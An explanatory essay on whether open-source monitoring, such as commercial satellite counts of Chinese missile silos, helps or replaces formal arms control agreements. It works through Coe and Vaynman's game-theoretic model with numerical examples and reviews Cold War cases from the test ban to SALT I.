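# Open-source monitoring and formal agreements: stepping stone or substitute?

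## What is open-source monitoring, and what does a formal agreement add?

Open-source monitoring means watching an activity through sources that anyone can look up or buy, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings and social media posts. Most people who do it work outside government, for universities, newspapers and research groups. They track missile bases, nuclear test sites and, more recently, the data centres where companies train AI models, and they don't need permission from the governments or firms involved. Governments have long used formal agreements to limit dangerous weapons, and these agreements usually include some way to check that each side complies. Open-source monitoring could make such agreements easier to reach, since both sides would start from the same facts, but it could also lead governments to think they already know enough and can skip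 the negotiation.

In 2021, for example, researchers studying commercial satellite images found large fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. (A silo is an underground shaft that holds an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, ready for launch.) Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, now count 320 silos in three fields. Reporters Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, also used satellite images to describe a network of new military sites nearby.

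If a satellite picture shows 300 silos, anyone can count them, but nobody can tell from the picture how many hold missiles. The count also doesn't establish how many silos the country is allowed to have, or who decides when two governments interpret the picture differently.

### Monitoring, verification and judgement

Monitoring is collecting information about an activity, whether or not any agreement covers it. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) points out that states monitor each other constantly. Verification uses monitoring, agreed procedures and judgement to decide whether a party is keeping a commitment it has made. According to *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (Podvig, 2022), monitoring is meant to give a picture of all relevant developments in a country, while verification is meant to reach a conclusion about specific obligations. Counting the 300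 silos is monitoring, but if the country has promised to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them, the same count becomes one input to verification.

Patton and Podvig divide verification into national monitoring, cooperative activities, and analysis that ends in a judgement. National monitoring includes what diplomats call national technical means (NTM), a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses to watch another state from outside its territory. An American reconnaissance satellite photographing the 300 silos is an example. According to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), negotiators have tended to avoid defining the term because states use the same systems for much besides arms control.

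Cooperative measures are steps a state takes to help others monitor it. The state might declare how many of its silos hold missiles, which takes little effort and reveals little. On-site inspection requires more cooperation. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in 2026. To confirm that a silo was empty under the treaty, inspectors first checked its coordinates by satellite navigation. The host then opened the silo door and let them look in from a distance.

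Open-source monitoring, like NTM, needs no help from the watched state, and the equipment is now good. *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (Moric, 2022) listed 300 commercial systems with a resolution of five metres or better. In a simulation, the pooled systems could image the Chinese fields every few hours, sharply enough to detect new construction or the loading of missiles.

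Open-source monitoring has not yet matched the simulation in practice. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial companies and found no widespread loading, though they accept that it may have happened unobserved. Patton and Podvig note that even when a silo is open, it is hard to tell from ordinary satellite photographs whether there is a missile inside.

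Warheads are even harder to count than silos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the table that accompanies the silo count, assigns 150 warheads to the silo missiles, assuming that China has produced about half of the warheads it will eventually want there. The 150 figure is a reasoned guess about production, and no satellite has imaged the warheads.

Someone then has to judge what the evidence shows, and for governments that judgement is partly political. Patton and Podvig observe that the same facts can lead to an accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on the politics at the time. The judgement also depends on what observers know about a country in general. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each pledged to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no provision for checking. Observers are certain that the United States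 did so, because American military planning and procurement are open enough to show it. They think Russia probably did too, but they are much less confident.

Verification is usually judged by whether a party could detect a significant violation in time to respond, so it doesn't have to catch everything. If the ceiling were 100 missiles, having 103 would hardly affect anyone's security. Patton and Podvig use 150 as their example of a substantial breach.

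### What an agreement adds

A formal agreement most obviously adds a limit. No agreement caps the number of silos China may build, so the 320 silos don't violate one. The limit also has to apply to the right object. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States considered hiding its new MX missiles among a much larger number of shelters, and one plan had 5,800 shelters for 310 missiles. Even if the Soviet Union had counted the shelters perfectly, it would have learned very little about the missiles.

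Counting rules turn the limit into arithmetic. The text of the *New START Treaty* (2010) sets three ceilings for each side:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on them
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not

Suppose that 100 of the 300 silos hold a missile with one warhead each. The silos would then use up 100 of the 700 deployed missiles and bombers allowed, 100 of the 1,550 deployed warheads, and 300 of the 800 launchers, because an empty silo still counts as a launcher. If each missile carried three warheads, the warhead count would rise to 300, but the silos would look the same in satellite images.

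Some of the rules are conventions that no observer could work out from images. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although a bomber can carry more. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) says that launchers counted until their owner had converted or eliminated them by the treaty's procedures, so emptying a silo did not remove it from the total. Kristensen and colleagues leave China's roughly 15 training silos at Jilantai out of their count of 320. New START treated training launchers as non-deployed launchers, which would bring the total to about 335. Either figure can be right, depending on whether training silos count, and two governments would have to agree on that rule.

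Declarations supply the baseline, the agreed starting count against which both sides judge later change. UNIDIR gives the example of a treaty that cuts troops by 10 per cent a year from a declared 35,000. Without that starting figure, neither side could tell from next year's count whether the other had made the cut. Some treaties have each party accept the other's opening figures automatically, while others let the parties negotiate the figures or confirm them through inspections. An outside count of 300 silos could also serve as a baseline, but however accurate it was, both governments would have to accept it first.

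Rights of access let inspectors check what cannot be seen from above. Without them, a dispute can remain unresolved, as one over China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur has. In February 2026 an American official accused China of having carried out a nuclear test there in June 2020, which China called groundless. The organisation that runs the global network for detecting tests had recorded two small seismic events on the date of the alleged test, but they were too weak for it to identify their cause with confidence. Norwegian seismologists could not rule out that one of them was a small earthquake. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force.

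A promise of non-interference commits each side not to obstruct the other's monitoring or conceal what the agreement covers. UNIDIR notes that the American–Soviet nuclear agreements prohibited interference with national technical means (NTM). China has made no such promise about its silos. In April and May 2024, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, one of the three fields. Kristensen and colleagues judged the covers too low for missiles to be loaded under them and linked them to repairs of faulty lids, which is probably right. With no agreement in place, China was free to put up the covers and had no obligation to explain them.

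Finally, an agreement can specify how the parties will settle a dispute. If it doesn't specify enough, more images may not help. The 1987 Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty broke down amid American charges that Russia had tested a cruise missile of forbidden range. The United States apparently showed Russia images of a test site, probably bought from a commercial provider, and Russia responded with commercial images of expanding American factories. Podvig and his co-author Decker Eveleth report that neither set of images helped resolve the dispute. Podvig thinks the parties could have resolved it if the treaty had included a way to verify a cruise missile's range, which a photograph of a launch site can't show.

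Obligations also make a state's refusal to cooperate informative. Podvig argues that in most compliance disputes the strongest evidence of a violation is a state's unwillingness to cooperate with the checks, and that the data from the checks matter less. That kind of evidence exists only where a state has agreed to cooperate. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, found no acknowledgement of the build-up in China's arms control white paper of November 2025. A source directly linked to the Chinese state did not discuss the silo project in public until September 2026, as the Croatian daily Jutarnji list reported in *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026). Those five years of near-silence would have been strong evidence of a violation if China had been under a duty to declare its silos, but without that duty they were uninformative.

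### Two hypotheses and three outcomes

The stepping-stone hypothesis is that open-source monitoring makes governments more likely to reach a formal agreement. It might provide a baseline, or let officials discuss things they would otherwise have to keep secret. When researchers published silo images in 2021, American officials, who had long been reluctant to release their own evidence, publicly endorsed the findings.

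The substitution hypothesis is that open-source monitoring makes governments less willing to negotiate an agreement or its verification. A government that can already count another country's silos may see less reason to make concessions for the right to inspect them. The government being monitored may also come to fear what inspectors could learn beyond what satellites already show. Podvig and Eveleth leave open whether new technology will make verification more effective and less intrusive or make states warier of verified arms control.

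The "or" in the substitution hypothesis matters, because there are three possible outcomes and people often run two of them together.

The governments may sign a treaty with inspections. For the 300 silos, the treaty could limit the number of missiles to 100, require declarations, and include the right to have silos opened.

They may sign a lighter treaty, which each side checks from outside. Podvig points out that a treaty with no verification clauses can still be verifiable, since NTM and analysis exist independently of it. The price is that the parties can limit only what they can see. They could cap silos at 300, which also caps the missiles in them at 300, but the number of warheads could be anything from zero to 900 if each missile can carry three. (The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call agreements of this sort closed deals, and those with access open deals.)

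Or they may sign nothing. The picture is public and no one owes anyone anything.

If monitoring leads governments to choose the lighter treaty over one with inspections, it has substituted for inspections. It has not substituted for agreement, because a binding limit still exists, along with a promise that a state can be caught breaking. Some invented numbers show why the distinction is worth keeping:

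| Outcome | Chance without open-source monitoring | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | 20% | 10% |
| Lighter treaty | 10% | 30% |
| No treaty | 70% | 60% |

Here the chance of some agreement rises from 30 to 40 per cent, as the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts, but the chance of inspections halves, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. Whether the change is welcome depends on how much the lost inspections would have found. If open-source monitoring were replacing agreement itself, the figure in the bottom row would rise.

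Real cases do not always fit the rows neatly. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, Russia and the United States both pledged to respect its numerical limits, but neither allowed inspections by the other or sent it data. A state can also make a pledge alone and then publicly demonstrate that it is keeping the pledge, which Patton and Podvig call demonstrative verification. Both cases involve a stated limit but no negotiated means of holding a state to it.

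### Why the question is hard to test

Suppose two governments sign a treaty on the 300 silos ten years after the picture appears. The picture may have helped, but they might equally have signed a treaty anyway, perhaps even sooner without the dispute the picture caused. Nobody can observe what governments would have done without the monitoring.

China's silos, for example, have been public knowledge since 2021, and no agreement has followed. Liang reports the Pentagon's view that Beijing has "no appetite" for arms control talks. The case is weak evidence for the substitution hypothesis, because China has long argued that the United States and Russia, with by far the largest arsenals, must cut first, and that position would probably have kept it out of talks even without open-source monitoring.

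The US government had its own satellites throughout, so it probably learned little from the public images. The images did change what everyone else knew and what American officials could say publicly. Studies of government satellites therefore provide only indirect evidence about the effects of open-source monitoring. Analysts also look hardest at the programmes that worry people most, where governments may already be keen to negotiate or may already have given up. Either would distort a simple comparison between closely watched programmes and neglected ones.

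Records of particular negotiations would be more telling. Records showing that negotiators
 had adopted an outside count as their baseline would support the stepping-stone hypothesis, while records showing that officials had dropped a demand for inspections because outside analysts could already see enough would support the substitution hypothesis. Such records are scarce, and governments often have reasons to give a different explanation in public.

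## In theory, does better outside monitoring make agreement more or less likely?

Nobody can observe what governments would have done without monitoring, so a model of their incentives is a useful place to start. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons because the access that reassures one side can also expose secrets that weaken the other. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Weapons are expensive, and two rivals could often save the money by negotiating the same settlement instead. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they so rarely do, because a state can let the other side inspect.

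In their model, better outside monitoring makes agreement more likely. One plausible change to the assumptions can reverse that result.

### How the model works

State A does the monitoring and state B might arm. In the silo example, B owns the 300 silos and could secretly load more missiles than it had promised. The two states also dispute something, such as territory or influence, that yields benefits worth 1 in each period. A period runs as follows:

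1. A either starts a costly conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the disputed benefits.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it and B bargains from a stronger position. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt at the start of the next period.

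"Conflict" here covers war, limited strikes, sanctions and an arms race, because all are costly ways for A to protect its relative power. The table lists the symbols and gives invented values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Weight of next period's benefits relative to this period's | 0.95 |
| $k$ | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| $\lambda$ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
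| $\tau_c$ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed to monitoring | varies |
| $\tau_o$ | The same chance while B is open to monitoring | varies |
| $W_n^B$ | B's value from conflict once it has new arms | 14 |
| $W_c^A$, $W_c^B$ | Each side's value from conflict while B is closed and has no new arms | 11.5 and 5.5 |
| $V_p^A$, $V_p^B$ | Each side's value after A catches B cheating and the deal ends | 11.5 and 5.5 |
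| $S$ | The gain from a deal | 3 |

If each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before ($\delta = 0.95$), benefits of 1 per period add up to $1/(1-\delta)$, or 20. The two states can divide all 20 if they lose nothing to weapons or conflict.

Without a deal, B will try to arm, because an attempt uses up 0.1 and brings a one-in-ten chance of raising B's value from 5.5 to 14, which is worth about 0.81 after discounting. If A tolerated this, the repeated attempts would use up about 0.7 of the 20 and B would end up with about 8.5, leaving A with 10.8. A gets 11.5 from conflict, so it chooses conflict. The two sides' values then add up to 17, so a deal that avoided the conflict would be worth 3 to them jointly, which is $S$.

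### When outside monitoring is enough

In a closed deal, B promises not to arm but admits no inspectors, and A makes it better offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the offers stop and the conflict begins. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible if and only if

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]S \ \ge\ -k+\delta\lambda[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the extra value of being armed, multiplied by the chance of success and discounted by one period, minus the cost of trying. In the example, this is 0.95 × 0.1 × (14 − 5.5) − 0.1, or about 0.71.

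The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. A can reward B with at most the whole gain from the deal, because A would prefer conflict to giving more. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The term in brackets is the chance that B loses the reward.

Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt ($\tau_c = 0.10$). B's chance of losing the reward is then 0.19 and its expected loss is 0.54. That is less than the temptation of 0.71, so B would cheat. A knows this and offers nothing. If $\tau_c$ rises to 0.20, the expected loss rises to 0.80 and B keeps its promise. The deal becomes possible at a $\tau_c$ of about 0.165.

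Coe and Vaynman's Corollary 1 is the general result that the two states will make a closed deal if and only if A can see enough on its own to outweigh B's temptation to cheat. A must see more when B can arm quickly or when a few secret weapons would matter a great deal. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

This provides a mechanism for the stepping-stone hypothesis, but also suggests that the effect will be uneven. Improving detection from 0.10 to 0.20 turns a conflict into an agreement, but improving it from 0.02 to 0.12 changes nothing, because B would still cheat.

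### What inspections add and what they give away

If outside monitoring falls short, B can accept inspections, which raise the chance of detection from $\tau_c$ to $\tau_o$. If inspections reveal only whether B is arming, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect (Corollary 2). If A could immediately detect every attempt to arm, it could respond as well as it would without a deal. The deal would not weaken A militarily, and both sides would avoid the losses from conflict.

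Real inspections reveal other things. A's value from conflict rises to $W_o^A$ while B is open, because inspectors may have learned where B is weak, and B's value may fall to $W_o^B$. An open deal still has to deter secret cheating, as a closed deal does, with $\tau_o$ in place of $\tau_c$ and the punishment adjusted for what A has learned. It also has to pass a second test:

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

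Here $V_c^B$ is B's value without a deal, which is 5.5 in the example. A must get at least $W_o^A$ from the deal, or it would do better to exploit what the inspectors have found. B must get at least as much as it could by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm. A deal is possible only if the 20 available is enough to satisfy both.

Suppose inspections raise the chance of detection to 0.40, lift A's value from conflict from 11.5 to 12, and cut B's from 5.5 to 5. The open deal works. If the inspections were so revealing that A's value rose to 14, the deal could give B at most 6. B would refuse, because it could get about 6.2 by barring inspectors and arming. In this example, inspections become too dangerous for B to accept once they lift A's value above about 13.8.

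Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement, and Corollary 3 combines it with the need for detection. When outside monitoring is not enough, an open deal occurs only if some level of access convinces A that B is complying and is also safe for B.

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on what else is near the thing being inspected. To check a ban on producing the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, inspectors would visit a small number of large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to visit many military bases, where they would see much more. Inspectors also have fewer secrets to discover in a state where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs. In Iraq before 2003, by contrast, a thorough search for banned weapons would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces while the United States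 was trying to overthrow him.

### How better monitoring can prevent a deal

In the model, unilateral monitoring can improve without changing how either side would fare in a conflict. This assumption makes the stepping-stone hypothesis easier to support. Coe and Vaynman conjecture that overhead imagery and intercepted electronic communications help explain why states made most of their arms control agreements in the second half of the twentieth century.

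But an image that helps A count B's weapons may also help A destroy them, or show A how few weapons it needs to build in response. The following extension, which is not in Coe and Vaynman's paper, allows for this. Suppose the improvement that raises $\tau_c$ from 0.10 to 0.20 also makes it easier for A to act alone, raising A's value from conflict from 11.5 to 12.5. B's value stays at 5.5, so the gain from a deal shrinks from 3 to 2.

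| | Detection from outside | A's value from conflict | Gain from a deal | Detection needed | Closed deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 0.10 | 11.5 | 3 | 0.165 | No |
| Better detection only | 0.20 | 11.5 | 3 | 0.165 | Yes |
| Better detection and a cheaper response | 0.20 | 12.5 | 2 | 0.30 | No |

In the bottom row, B's temptation to cheat is still 0.71, but A has less to reward B with, so B's expected loss from cheating falls below that, to 0.53. A deal fails because A now has too little to gain from one, whereas before the improvement A could see too little for one to work. This is the strong form of the substitution effect, in which monitoring replaces the agreement itself.

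Even a small advantage for A can make the deal fail. With detection at 0.20, this happens once A's value from conflict has risen by more than about 0.34. The deal can fail even if the improvement only shifts value from B to A and leaves the gain from a deal at 3. If A's value rose by 1 and B's fell by 1, B would be more tempted to arm, and the detection needed would rise to just over the available 0.20.

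So whether better monitoring makes agreement more or less likely depends on how much it improves detection compared with how much it improves A's ability to act alone. That ratio probably varies a lot between weapons. A silo can't move, so once A has its coordinates, more frequent images help a little with counting missiles and hardly at all with targeting them. A missile on a truck survives by hiding, and images frequent enough to keep count of the trucks would also help A considerably in targeting them.

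The effect also varies between governments. Public images probably add little to what American satellites already provide, but they could improve both detection and military options for a country without satellites.

### When outside monitoring replaces inspections

The third case starts from the open deal above, with detection at 0.40 and modest military leakage. Outside monitoring alone then improves to 0.20, this time without increasing A's ability to act alone. A closed deal is now possible as well. Coe and Vaynman's conditions establish which deals can work, but not which of two workable deals the states will choose.

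But the two deals divide the benefits differently. The table assumes that A offers B just enough to keep B from cheating. The last column gives the chance that B would arm before A caught it if B cheated in every period anyway.

| Outcome | A's value | B's value | Chance that a persistent cheat succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 11.5 | 5.5 | – |
| Open deal, detection 0.40 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 22% |
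| Closed deal, detection 0.20 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 36% |

A prefers the open deal, because it can catch and punish cheating more easily and so needs to offer B less. B prefers the closed deal. Before outside monitoring improved, B had to choose between inspections and conflict. Now it can refuse inspectors and hold out for the closed deal, knowing that A would rather accept that than fight. Better outside monitoring therefore strengthens the bargaining position of the state that doesn't want inspections, even if the monitoring state still wants them.

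If the numbers are right, B complies with either deal, and losing the inspections matters little. But no government knows the numbers. If being armed were worth 15 to B instead of 14, the closed deal would no longer deter it. The open deal still would, comfortably, so giving up inspections means giving up that margin for error.

### Better monitoring as better spying

New technologies such as small satellites and AI can collect and process more information. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that this won't always make arms control easier, because a state can use the same information to gain a military advantage. Vaynman proposes judging a technology by its effect on unilateral monitoring, concealment, and the degree to which states can demonstrate control over the information.

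In the model, better unilateral monitoring raises $\tau_c$ and better concealment lowers it. Control over information determines how much A's value from conflict rises as B opens up. During the Cold War, for example, American negotiators devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without exposing the technical details of other missiles.

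Open-source monitoring can raise $\tau_c$, but it gives the monitored state very little control over what others see. A commercial satellite photographs whatever lies in its field of view, and anyone with the money can buy the picture. A careful research group may blur an image or withhold coordinates, but the state cannot ensure that every other buyer does the same.

The model treats $\tau_c$ as fixed, but a real government that dislikes being watched can conceal its activities, for example by building roofs over its sites. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that technologies such as remote sensing don't independently help or hinder the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because states take countervailing steps. Better commercial satellites may therefore increase detection for a few years and then lose some of their effect.

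A promise of non-interference helps keep $\tau_c$ from falling, which gives A one reason to want an agreement even if it relies entirely on outside monitoring.

### How the technology changes the trade-off

Some weapons are much easier to monitor from outside than others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about the race to build superintelligent AI, draws on a theory of these differences by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023). In their theory, a state has to look more closely at a technology when its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. The state will also see more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy.

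| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear materials) | A "dead zone" with almost no workable agreements (cyber weapons, drones) |

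Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies into these categories. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. The five cases in the dead zone produced one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Sixteen cases involved technologies that were easy to tell apart but widely used. In eight of those, states agreed on limits without any cooperative measures.

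For outside monitoring, the first property matters most. Better images raise the chance of detection when the military and civilian versions look different, as a warship and a cargo ship do. When the two look the same, $\tau_c$ will barely change however sharp the images get.

Changes in the technology itself can also make weapons easier to monitor. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, and American intelligence struggled to tell the two apart. By 1971 it could do so easily. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to changes in the rockets and especially in how the Soviet Union deployed them. Missiles moved into hardened silos, while larger space launchers kept flying from well-known sites. They give little credit to improvements in satellites. If they are right, some of the success that people credit to better monitoring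 came from weapons becoming easier to recognise.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence supports the general pattern better than any precise claim about it. The most favourable category contains only two cases and the dead zone only five. The two researchers also judged both the properties of each technology and why negotiations over it succeeded or failed. Still, agreements are scarce where states need close inspection and fear it most, which fits the model well. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.

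### False alarms, other states and disputed evidence

In the model, A sometimes misses cheating but never sees cheating that did not happen. This is one of three simplifications that matter particularly for open-source monitoring. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would leave their results qualitatively the same, though more frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain.

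In the worked example, even rare false alarms can cancel the benefit of better detection. Suppose A has a 1 per cent chance in each period of wrongly concluding that B has armed, and any alarm ends the deal. The deal is then worth less to both sides, so B has less reason to protect it. The detection probability needed to sustain the deal rises from 0.165 to about 0.23, so an improvement to 0.20 is no longer enough.

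When many independent groups search the same images, they will find more violations but also make more mistakes. The seismic events at Lop Nur show that a signal can stay ambiguous for a long time. Governments can limit the damage by consulting before they punish, which a formal agreement can require but a research group that publishes an alarming image can't.

The basic model also has only two states, and only one of them can arm. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman let both sides arm and monitor each other. The gain from a closed deal must then outweigh both sides' temptations to arm at once. Suppose A could arm at the same cost and odds as B, raising its value from 11.5 to 14, with everything else unchanged. The deal that worked before would collapse if each side detected the other's failed attempts 20 per cent of the time, but it would survive if B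 detected A's attempts 90 per cent of the time. A government that wants a closed deal therefore has some reason to welcome outsiders who watch its own programmes.

Outside monitors also inform countries that are not party to the deal. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting B and reporting only whether it had complied. Open-source analysts instead publish the evidence and leave readers to judge whether B complied, so B's neighbours and domestic enemies see whatever A sees.

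Finally, the model assumes that A's signal is public and that both sides agree on what it means. If they don't, A may end the deal as punishment and B may see that as betrayal. B may also fear that A will invent a violation to avoid giving the promised reward, which makes the deal less attractive to B from the start.

Open-source monitoring could help here even if A learned nothing new from it. A government that bases an accusation on secret intelligence is asking other countries to trust it, but if the evidence is commercial images, they can buy images and check the accusation themselves. Public monitoring may also deter B better than secret monitoring of the same quality, because a chance of detection can deter B only if B knows about it. None of this helps if the images aren't relevant to the disputed fact, as in the INF Treaty dispute over a missile's range.

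## Did monitoring from outside lead to the Cold War treaties?

The Cold War is the closest thing to a long-run test. For more than thirty years the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other with seismometers, spy planes and satellites, and in that time they signed some treaties and failed to sign others. Monitoring from outside probably made several of the agreements possible, and it largely determined which weapons they limited, but it explains much less about when governments agreed.

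The Cold War is an imperfect test of open-source monitoring, because governments owned the equipment and kept it and its findings secret. Secret monitoring could convince a president that a treaty was safe to sign, but it couldn't inform other countries or the public, and the two delegations had no shared photographs to discuss.

### The test ban, 1958–1963

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all testing. Scientists from both sides first met in Geneva to establish what instruments could detect. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty,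 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the others did the same. This shared assessment of monitoring helped to start the negotiation, though the Soviet Union had also put pressure on Washington by halting its own tests in March.

Underground tests caused the trouble, because seismologists often couldn't tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious events. New American data, which turned out to be misleading, then suggested that the Geneva scientists had badly underestimated the problem, and this drove the two sides further apart.

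By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their main differences to how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend small underground tests. Their leaders might have settled both at a summit in Paris that May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance was lost. Outside monitoring had helped to prevent an agreement. The U-2 had entered Soviet airspace illegally, whereas a satellite can legally pass over any country.

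The dispute over the number of inspections continued. American scientists wanted to inspect about one in five of the events that seismometers couldn't identify. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year, which implied at most 12 inspections. American estimates of up to 100 implied up to 20. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and then returned to two or three. By February 1963, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States had come down to seven.

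If there were 60 unidentified events a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would give each event a 5 per cent chance of a visit, and seven would give it about 12 per cent. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, so those events would have had a higher chance. Soviet officials said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered three inspections. Dean (1963) denied this in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He objected that a country with three inspections would always want to keep some in reserve, so it would really have only one.

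Dean also told the Soviet side that the United States could accept fewer than 12 inspections partly because of Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. The concession brought the two sides closer, and Dean's explanation is rare direct evidence of officials accepting fewer inspections because outside monitoring had improved.

Outside monitoring didn't bring Moscow and Washington close enough to agree, and the remaining gap probably had causes other than seismology. Khrushchev later wrote that if Moscow had admitted inspectors, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought continued testing was essential to American superiority. Better seismometers would have weakened the case for inspectors, but the Chiefs would still have wanted to test.

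In the end, the three governments left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it needed no inspectors. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an oral history by former American diplomats, puts the final negotiation at 21 days from the opening meeting to signature.

However, the United States had first proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, after the Geneva scientists had judged atmospheric tests easy to detect. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Monitoring had already been good enough for four years when the politics changed after the Cuban missile crisis. The former diplomat James Goodby gives other reasons why both sides had resisted exempting underground tests. Moscow thought that the United States and Britain would be better at testing underground,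 and other countries could still develop nuclear weapons that way. After 1963 underground testing became routine.

### From the Freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Coe and Vaynman compare this failed proposal with SALT I, the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1972. The proposal and SALT I covered similar weapons, so the comparison may show what changed between 1964 and 1972.

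The United States asked for extensive inspections to verify the Freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials themselves worried that Soviet inspectors would learn about American warheads, and they decided that opening certain production plants was not in the national interest. But they believed that without such access they couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union was complying. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, outside monitoring was too weak for a closed deal, and inspections would have revealed too much for an open one.

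By the time of SALT, American officials thought satellites were good enough and dropped their demand for inspections. Satellites could reliably detect silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators switched to limiting launchers.

The American position in SALT depended heavily on satellites. In 1969, to save money, the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, a planned satellite that would photograph large areas in fine detail. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* (2022) recounts that the CIA official Roland Inlow responded with papers showing that the American proposals for SALT all assumed that HEXAGON's pictures would be available. Nixon reversed the cancellation, so the prospect of a treaty also led to better monitoring.

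Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I to the arrival of spy satellites, but the dates only loosely support this. CORONA, the first successful American programme, began returning photographs in August 1960. By June 1964 it had photographed all 25 of the Soviet Union's ICBM complexes, according to a history that Moric quotes. Washington therefore already had good information about the launch sites in the year of the Freeze proposal.

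Confidence in the satellites grew afterwards, and officials acted on it whether or not it was justified. A 1968 intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, because analysts were sure that CORONA would have photographed them. Some of this confidence was excessive, and officers at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, tried to correct what one called the "patent optimism" of government studies on verification.

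Another weakness of the comparison is that the Soviet Union had fewer long-range weapons than the United States in 1964 but was roughly equal by 1972. A freeze in 1964 would have kept it behind, so Moscow might well have refused even with perfect satellites.

The other half of SALT I was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. A third site would have been hard to hide from HEXAGON. American officials had much more trouble telling whether the Soviet Union could upgrade an anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, to do the same job, and they had argued about this for years. During the talks in 1970, a Soviet official told them something the satellites could not show, that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually every component. The CIA had been saying much the same, and one of its analysts thought the admission largely ended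 the argument.

### The promise not to interfere

Once both governments relied on satellites, they had a reason to protect them. The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970, and NATO members worried that SALT might not forbid interference with satellites. Soviet negotiators also wanted their own satellites protected.

Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side would verify compliance using its own national technical means, in line with international law. Neither would interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything to impede verification. But the ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under cover could continue doing so.

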